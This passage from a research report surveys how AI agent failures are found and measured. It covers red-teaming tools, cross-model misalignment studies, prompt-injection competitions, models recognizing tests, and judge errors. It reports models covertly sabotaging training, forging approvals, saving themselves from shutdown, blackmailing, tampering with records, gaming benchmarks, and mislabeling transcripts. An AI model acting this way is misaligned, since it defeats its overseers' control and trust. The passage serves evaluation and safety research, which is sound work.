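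Siren also shows that a rate can depend heavily on the scenarios' wording. With 1,700 scenarios, the 95% interval around a rate of 25% extends only about two percentage points either way. But Faisal reports that when Anthropic removed instructions that gave the agent broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly, the rate of reaching outside fell by 23 to 26 points for five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six points. Anyone comparing two companies' escape rates therefore needs to know what instructions the agents received as well as how many runs there were.

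## Red-teaming many models for the same failure

Testers can estimate the rate of a failure only after somebody has found it, and red-teaming finds many of the new ones. A red-teamer keeps changing the situation until the model does something wrong. One success shows that the failure exists but not how common it is, because the red-teamer has set aside the situations in which the model behaved well.

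To find out whether the failure recurs, a tester has to stop changing the scenario and run it on other models, which fills in one column of the failure matrix. The tester should treat every model alike when measuring recurrence, rather than follow whatever looks promising in a particular model, as they should when searching for failures.

### How Petri works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool that automates most of a red-teamer's work. Anthropic and the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describe five steps in an audit.

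1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of the situation to test. One built-in seed concerns sycophancy toward a user who is having a manic episode.
2. A language model called the auditor makes a plan, invents the user and the setting, and writes a system prompt for the target, the model under test.
3. The auditor talks to the target for up to 30 turns. If the target tries to use a tool, such as email, the auditor makes up the result, so no real email goes out. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
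4. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy, and cites the messages that support each score.
5. Researchers read the most worrying transcripts, decide whether the failures are real, and often revise the seed and start again.

Petri's auditor can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, which makes Petri better at finding failures than at measuring how often they occur. A target that misbehaves on the auditor's fifth attempt may get the same score as one that misbehaves on the first.

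In the first study, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. The models' failures included deceiving users, undermining oversight and cooperating with misuse. Some models also tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. In these tests, an agent at a fictional company found evidence of misconduct in the files while doing a routine task, such as summarizing documents.

Anthropic then changed one feature of the situation at a time for seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model had its lowest score, or nearly its lowest, when Anthropic removed the instructions that gave the agent freedom to act. This common response is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar scores would be. Some models tried to report a company even when its supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

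Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) brought the number of seeds to 181 and added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Two auditor models ran every seed on each target, and three judge models scored each target's 362 transcripts, so no single auditor or judge determined the results. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could trigger a behavior.

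Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish tests the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that other companies would see the results as neutral. Doubts about neutrality were reasonable, because in Anthropic's own first study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. The change of owner does not remove any bias already in the seeds and scoring instructions, but outsiders can inspect both.

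### Bloom and ProbeLLM

Two other tools automate different parts of the work.

| | Petri | Bloom | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A situation | A behavior | Benchmark questions |
| Adapts to each model by | Steering and restarting conversations | Continuing conversations without restarts | Searching separately for each model's errors |
| Decides what counts as a failure by | A judge model's scores | A judge model's scores | Comparison with a verified answer |
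| Main result | Transcripts to read | A failure rate | Groups of similar errors |

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) recommends finding a behavior with Petri and then measuring it with Bloom. Bloom has four stages. A language model first studies a description of the behavior, then writes many scenarios that might bring it out. Next, a model acts out the scenarios with the model being tested, playing the user and simulating any tools. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The failure rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

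Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviors, including sabotage and self-preservation, in 16 models. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behavior and model, or 19,200 in total. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 on 40 transcripts.

Bloom was also tested on deliberately planted behavior. Hidden instructions gave a Claude model ten odd habits, one at a time, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model already did about as much as the altered one.

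Results still depended on which model played the user. For one habit, the altered model scored about six points above the normal one with most models in that role, but only one point above it with GPT-5. Comparing targets is therefore fair only if the same model plays the user for all of them. Bloom also writes new scenarios each time, so two targets usually face similar but not identical tests. Testers who need identical prompts can use a mode limited to one question and one reply.

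*ProbeLLM* looks for wrong answers to questions with checkable solutions. A language model with web search and a programming tool writes a new question and verifies the answer, then the target tries it. The search alternates between new topics and small variations on earlier questions. To decide which earlier question to build on, it gives each one a priority:

Priority = failure rate of its variations + β√(ln N / n)

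Here n is the number of variations tried so far, N is the number tried from the question one level up, and β controls how much the search favors questions it has explored little. If β is 0.5 and N is 12, a question with six failures in ten variations has a priority of 0.85, and a question with one failure in two variations has a priority of 1.06, so the search tries the second question next.

Searching for each model's errors separately costs less than 10 cents per test case, but it doesn't show which errors models share. On questions that started from the MMLU benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B failed 86% and DeepSeek V3.2 failed 36%, but the search had given each model a different set of questions, steered toward that model's weaknesses. To build a failure matrix, a tester would have to give every model the questions from all the searches.

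### Four failures in 14 models

For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch and colleagues used Petri to search for failures, then checked how widely those failures recurred. They tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though they did not run every test on every model. In three scenarios, they ran each model 20 times and had GPT-5.5 judge the transcripts.

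In the first, the training-pipeline scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced data with zeros. The research team wanted to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw consent, but the project lead had made a final decision and restricted where the agent could post. Gemini reasoned that the team would restart a canceled job, so it should "intervene subtly". It admitted what it had done only when the lead asked specific questions about the run.

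In the second scenario, an agent worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a startup and had paid himself $35,000. The founder asked the agent to send investors a misleading figure and then clean up the company's records. In the third, an agent at an AI company found evidence that a published safety claim was wrong, and management told it to drop the matter.

| Failure | Models with at least one case | Runs with the failure | Main models used to develop the scenario |
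|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging the training | 2 of 12 | 12 of 240 | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Any unauthorized intervention in the training | 12 of 12 | 100 of 240 | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Altering records to hide the payment | 11 of 13 | 119 of 260 | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | 7 of 13 | 9 of 260 | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

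A model could do well in one scenario and badly in another. Grok 4.3 interfered with the training in only 3 of 20 runs but altered the founder's records in 19 of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered in 11 runs and never altered the records. One possible reason is that a model inclined to obey will leave the training alone but will also help a dishonest user. If so, training models to obey more consistently could reduce one shared failure and worsen another.

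The fourth test used models as judges. Each judge read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether Sonnet had followed it. In the prompt, Lynch and colleagues warned the judges that a truthful "no" would help train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

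This failure is shared mainly within one developer's models, although the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. It also creates a problem for red-teaming, because a judge with the same bias as the models it is judging may miss a failure common to all of them. In a small test where the Petri auditor also labeled the target's behavior, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

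### One scenario with two failures

The pipeline scenario tested whether an agent would override a final decision and whether it would admit having done so. All 12 models overrode the decision at least twice, but only two hid any of their interventions. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid 11 of its 19, and Kimi K2.6 hid one, an unauthorized backup. The 11 models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened openly in 80 of 220 runs, for example by putting the job on hold and telling the team.

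In the same 240 runs, models from all six developers overrode the decision, while concealment was largely specific to one model. All six developers therefore have reason to train agents to object or refuse instead of overriding decisions. A company using the agents could also limit their permission to change a training job. Concealment is more dangerous, because a team that doesn't know about the change may release the wrong model, but on this evidence it is mainly a problem for Google to investigate.

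Gemini 3.1 Pro also concealed its actions in other scenarios. As a cybersecurity agent, it made unauthorized changes and forged its supervisor's name as the approver. When facing shutdown, it secretly saved a copy of its memory files. These cases came from searches and have no failure rates, but they suggest a broader tendency to conceal. In 12 of its 20 pipeline runs, the model also voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real work.

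### Earlier comparisons from 2025

The 2026 study followed one from 2025 that tested 16 models in fictional companies. In the earlier study's best-known scenario, an agent could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Models from several developers did so, and in other scenarios they took part in corporate espionage or actions that would lead to a person's death. The 2025 study showed that harmful behavior by agents was not limited to one developer's models, but the models it tested are now far behind the leading ones.

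Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Developers know those scenarios, which weakens the progress as evidence of general improvement. The 2026 researchers changed the situations and found other failures in newer models. The two studies measured different behaviors, so their results don't show whether agents have become better or worse overall.

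In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. The Claude models were better than most of the OpenAI models at following a system prompt when a user tried to override it, but less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up.

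Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

The exchange gave each company tests that it had not designed around its own models. OpenAI said that Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" went beyond its usual priorities. But the companies made only minimal changes to their tests, and OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as exact comparisons. One test used conversations in which people had made particular OpenAI models disobey their instructions. OpenAI replayed the user messages to Claude, which did well, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had searched for messages that would work on Claude.

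### Whether attacks transfer between models

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it first worked on. The best evidence of transfer comes from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people try to make AI agents break their rules in simulated settings.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Successful attacks often worked on other models too, especially those from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

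*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

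The researchers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on the 13 models and two others. (Four models that could not process images skipped some of the attacks.)

| Model the attacks had originally beaten | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
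| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, usually worked on the others, while attacks that beat vulnerable models rarely worked on resistant ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the strongest attacks exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But the same pattern would appear if attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance. An attack strong enough to beat Opus 4.5 would then beat most other models, even if they shared no particular weakness.

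A tester could separate these explanations by checking whether attacks transfer better between related models than between unrelated models that are equally resistant. In the 2025 competition, attacks often transferred between models from one developer, which fits the idea of specific shared weaknesses, but the comparison did not adjust for resistance. In the later competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked better on Opus 4.5 than attacks that had beaten any other model. But Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the most resistant models, so either explanation could account for this result.

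The exact transfer rates are uncertain. Only 44 of the selected attacks came from Opus 4.5, so a measured transfer rate of 50% for those attacks would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Many attacks also failed when the researchers retried them on the model they had originally beaten, so one failed attempt on another model doesn't show that the model is immune. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, which may have raised the transfer rates.

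Transfer matters in practice even if its cause is unclear. In the largest group of nearly identical attacks, 63 submissions from one participant worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. One person who finds such an attack can threaten the customers of several companies at once.

### Bias from the search

Search bias arises when testers develop a scenario on a few models and then use it to compare many. Suppose ten models are equally prone to a failure, and each version of a scenario has an independent 10% chance of triggering it in each model. A tester rewrites the scenario until Model 1 fails, then runs that version on the other nine. On average only 0.9 of them will fail, so the tester will probably conclude that the failure is specific to Model 1. If the tester had tried 22 versions on every model, each model would have had a 90% chance of failing at least once.

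The bias can also make a failure look more common than it is if a tester keeps the drafts that most models fail, much as Shi and colleagues did when choosing tasks for Harbor-Index. Petri's developers suggest trying draft seeds on a few models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find a working scenario, but it favors the kinds of failure those models have.

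A simple check is to recalculate the failure rates without the models used to develop the scenarios. Without Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of unauthorized intervention in the pipeline scenario falls from 42% to 37%. Without Opus 4.5, the rate of record tampering in the fraud scenario rises from 46% to 49%. GPT-5.2, the other main model used to develop that scenario, was not part of the final comparison. Both failures therefore recur well beyond the models used in development.

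The covert sabotage results are harder to interpret, because leaving out those two models reduces them to one case in 200 runs. The remaining models may lack the tendency, or they may show it only in a different version of the scenario. Opus 4.5 offers some support for the first explanation, because it showed no covert sabotage in 20 runs even though Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly on that model. The second explanation could still be true of the other ten.

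To test it, researchers would need to search equally hard on every model, using the same auditors and number of drafts. They could then run the most effective scenario for each model on all the others, much as Dziemian and colleagues did with attacks. With 14 models and 20 runs for each pairing of scenario and model, this would take 3,920 runs, compared with 280 for a single scenario. The competition also spread the search more evenly by hiding the models' names and listing them in a different order for each participant. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers.

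Lynch and colleagues propose fixed scenarios that all testers would share and that favor no developer's models. These would make comparisons fairer and take much less work than repeating the search for every model. However, shared scenarios can leak into training like any other test data, so testers would have to keep some private and replace them regularly. Gray Swan plans quarterly competitions with new scenarios.

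## Whether test results hold in real use

Running the same scenario on every model makes a comparison fairer, but one flaw in the test can then affect every result. Fourteen models might all behave well because they detect that they are being tested, or all seem to misbehave because one judge model misclassifies their responses. They might also all pass because no scenario covers the situation in which they would fail.

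### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test, or by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about testing. They can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). AUC here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Small differences between models mean little, because asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing those that suit each one, could lower a model's score by up to 0.08.

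Models also mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models chances to sabotage safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and a preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous robot tasks, models suspected a test in 19% of the cases that needed a single reply and 6% of those in which they controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases.

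Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen.

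In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which cites those figures, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) checked whether activations could reveal this silent recognition. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of activation-reading tool they tried could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

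The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether the tools could detect a model recognizing exam questions, which should be the easy case. The researchers had calibrated the tools on the original model, so the extra training may have made them less accurate. Still, the result is a reason for caution about internal measurements of commercial models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites one such measurement from Anthropic's documentation, in which 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% from Opus 5.5 showed signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice.

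### What awareness does to behavior

A common worry is that models behave better in tests than in real use. *SayDo* offers some support for this, reporting that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. But the more obviously dangerous tasks may have made the model both more suspicious and more careful, in which case its suspicion didn't cause the difference.

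Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and true and false information moved success rates in opposite directions. A failure matrix built from those tests would have shown a weakness common to all six models, even though some of it came from models misjudging what the testers wanted.

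Awareness of being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### Making tests more realistic

In a Petri audit, the auditor model's mistakes can reveal that the situation is a test. For example, a simulated user may behave oddly, or a simulated tool may return an implausible result. To reduce this problem, Anthropic added a filter for implausible messages and more detailed scenario descriptions in Petri 2.0. On Claude models, the filter cut spoken evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new descriptions by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. Some models also took fewer unrequested actions, but apparently because the opportunities to misbehave had become too subtle for them to notice.

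Counting how often a model's output mentions a possible test is a poor way to measure an audit's realism if the model can suspect a test without mentioning it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) therefore uses the realism win rate. A judge model compares one audit transcript with one real transcript, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit as the real one. A perfectly realistic audit would score about 50%.

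Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to work from. In audits where a coding agent could cheat on an impossible task, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before, which suggests that the poor realism of the earlier audits hadn't affected how often it cheated.

Real materials helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the story, and then it reached only 19.3%. Some of this suspicion may be harmless because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the model would also be suspicious if the same strange task came up in real use, so the test would still represent its behavior.

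In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor write four drafts of each message. A copy of the target model flagged anything in the drafts that looked like a test, the auditor revised them, and the copy selected the most realistic one.

| Target | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with criticized drafts |
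|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Each target judged its own audits, so the figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may be low because these models are better at spotting a test. Dish, the add-on that runs a coding agent inside its real software, also raised win rates on coding scenarios, from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

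In a separate experiment with up to 11 rounds of criticism, Opus 4.7's average score for voiced suspicion fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, but it still picked out the audit in 89% of pairs. Revising a test until the model stops voicing suspicion can therefore leave the test easy to recognize.

Greater realism also changed which failures appeared. In ordinary Petri audits, GPT-5.5 took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic versions applied less pressure and included a person the model could contact, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic versions because it went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. A developer relying on the ordinary audits would have worked on preventing the drastic actions and might have missed the compliance with harmful requests.

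### When the judge is wrong

A model can be a bad judge because it makes the same mistakes as the models it scores. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 right, all among the judge's 80, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 more. The judge marks all of these correct, so the model scores 72%. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 10 that the judge missed. It gets no credit for those 10 but does get credit for 6 mistakes it shares with the judge, so it scores 86%. The measured gap between the models is 14 points, although the real gap is 30.

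If every model gives the same wrong answer as the judge, that column of the failure matrix contains only 0s. A judge that shares the models' errors is therefore most likely to miss the recurring failures that a population test is meant to find.

A judge model can also report a recurring failure that didn't happen. Saban gave three agents programming work that included an instruction to send data to an outsider. A judge model read the transcripts, while the sandbox recorded whether the agent had run a network command.

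| Type of attack | Model | Runs | Success according to the judge | Success according to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Cognitive load | GPT-5.4 | 90 | 73% | 0% |
| Cognitive load | GPT-5.4-mini | 90 | 96% | 0% |
| Split action | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0% | 30% |
| Split action | GPT-5.4 | 90 | 77% | 92% |
| Split action | GPT-5.4-mini | 90 | 96% | 98% |

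In the cognitive-load attacks, the judge overstated the success rate by 73 to 100 percentage points. The agents had written the malicious script as a dry run or pseudocode without executing it, and the judge counted this as carrying out the attack. Saban concludes that the testing setup failed, not the models. That seems right about the data theft, although most of the agents also didn't refuse.

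The split-action attacks put a harmless step before the harmful one. On these attacks, the judge missed all nine of Sonnet 4.6's real failures, so a tester can't correct the judge's results by assuming that it always overcounts failures.

If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can adjust its results:

True rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge detects 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of clean runs. If 14 models never fail, the judge will still flag about 10% of each model's runs, so the failure will seem to recur across all 14. If another model really fails in 20% of runs, the judge will flag 24% of them. Correcting for the judge's errors gives (24 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 20%. But the judge's error rates can differ from one model to another, so Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge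 against known answers.

When no log or answer key exists, people have to supply the correct answers. In Souly and colleagues' study, a judge flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but every flagged run in the sample that people read was a false alarm. Ahlqvist and colleagues labeled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge agreed more closely with people when it scored one trait at a time. But at least one version of the judge had already flagged each of those transcripts, so the sample couldn't include cases that every version missed. To find such cases, a tester also has to label some unflagged runs.

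Adding a second judge from another developer is cheaper than collecting human labels. *SayDo*'s two classifiers, from different model families, agreed closely about which runs showed evaluation awareness (kappa of 0.85 to 0.92). Agreement like this helps rule out a quirk of one company's model, such as the Claude judges' bias about ethical refusals, but not a mistake that both judges share.

### Situations that nobody tests

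More realistic tests and better judges won't reveal failures in scenarios that nobody has written. Anthropic learned of its models' attacks on real systems from old records, not from a test designed to find them.

Researchers can estimate how much an audit misses by planting a behavior in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to train in each behavior, then two methods to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models, one for each combination. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behavior, succeeding if any guess was right.

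| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri's results from its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

Petri's results made the investigator slightly worse overall, because it spent its time following Petri's leads instead of exploring. They did help it find one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri and 17 without. But it found an excessive concern for animals in only 37 attempts with Petri, compared with 60 without. The standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit serious sabotage, so they are unlikely to bring out its views on animals.

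Some planted behaviors appear only in a narrow situation. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. It did much better with a tool that had the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users from Anthropic. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts on two of these models.

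AuditBench is more useful for exposing weak audits than for certifying good ones. An audit that finds planted flattery may still miss a behavior that arose during ordinary training, since deliberate training on one habit may leave clearer traces. The main results come from variants of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. Average success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, depending on how the researchers planted and concealed the behavior. Nobody knows which group most resembles a commercial model with a real problem. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model.

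In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two normal models. A human auditor, working from Petri's results, identified all five correctly within two hours. Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, which got lost among thousands of others. A table of average scores for many models could hide a saboteur in the same way, so testers should read each model's worst transcripts. However, these saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that behaved well whenever it suspected one.

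Testers can find some of the missing situations in records of real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue from a real coding session. The auditor doesn't have to invent a believable opening, and the tasks are ones people really give to agents. The method helps less with situations still too rare to appear in the records.

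### When imperfect tests are still useful

A tester might accept all these faults but argue that the results are still useful for comparing models or warning developers early. If every model fails half as often in a test as in real use, a model that fails 20% of the time in real use will still fail twice as often in the test as one that fails 10% of the time. The comparison works as long as the test changes both models' failure rates by about the same proportion.

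Newer models may not meet that condition. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a small experiment in which two Claude models had a chance to cheat on a task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rates were 53% and 7%. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and nearly eight times as often with it. Testers can check for this effect by running part of any test with and without such a line. If the models react to it very differently, their scores aren't comparable.

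An early warning doesn't require comparable scores. One transcript in which a model deletes a customer's files is enough to justify a closer look, if a person or a log confirms what happened. But the transcript doesn't show that the model would do the same in real use, as GPT-5.5's emails to regulators illustrate, so a developer should repeat the test in a more realistic setting before retraining the model. A test that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because the model may have recognized the test or never encountered the situation that causes the failure.

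## Incident databases and what they can show

Incident records can suggest situations that testers hadn't thought to try. In March 2026, delivery robots from two companies, Serve Robotics and Coco, reportedly crashed into Chicago bus shelters within two days of each other. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists both crashes among the new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms from AI. The Serve robot reportedly failed to detect glass, while the title of the Coco entry gives no cause. Two crashes are too few to establish a recurring failure, but they are reason enough to test every company's sidewalk robots in front of a glass panel.

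### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed definitions that regulators in different countries could share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

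- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. Near misses count as hazards.

The definitions are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, financial loss as harm to property, and deliberate misuse as use of an AI system. A scam that uses a cloned voice is therefore an AI incident even if the voice software worked as its developer intended.

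The OECD's definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard can be hard to apply to entries in the AI Incident Database. In one entry, from January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and its passenger got out. If nobody was hurt and the trains ran normally, this was a near miss and so a hazard. But the OECD sets no minimum for disruption of infrastructure or harm to health, so a train delay or the passenger's distress might make it an incident.

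In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, and carried on when told to stop. This was a hazard if no emails were lost, but arguably an incident if some were, because the agent would have harmed Yue's property. Under a definition that also counts unauthorized actions, it was an incident either way.

The agent's failure to obey a command to stop is the same whether or not any emails survived. Luck often decides whether a failure becomes an incident or remains a hazard, so someone looking for recurring failures should collect both. The distinction matters more for legal reporting duties, such as the EU AI Act's rule on serious incidents.

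### Three public collections

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review the submissions and also look for cases themselves. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers its entries automatically from the news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a third collection, a tracker that reclassifies the AI Incident Database's records.

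| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Public submissions and editors' research | Automated search of international news | AI Incident Database |
| Who checks them | Human editors | Language models | Language models, with human spot checks |
| Classification | Several lists of harms and technical causes | Incident or hazard, type of harm, severity, industry and more | Risk, cause, and 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale |
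| Size in 2026 | 1,597 records (July) | About 18,100 entries (October) | About 1,600 records |

The OECD's monitor has about 11 times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but entry counts are a poor measure of how many failures each contains. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service first scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then label each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

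Some of the resulting labels are doubtful. In October 2026 the monitor listed a North Korean missile test as an incident, although its summary mentions no injury or damage. It also listed a speech by SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as a hazard because he had warned about superintelligent AI, but a warning is not an event in which an AI system nearly caused harm.

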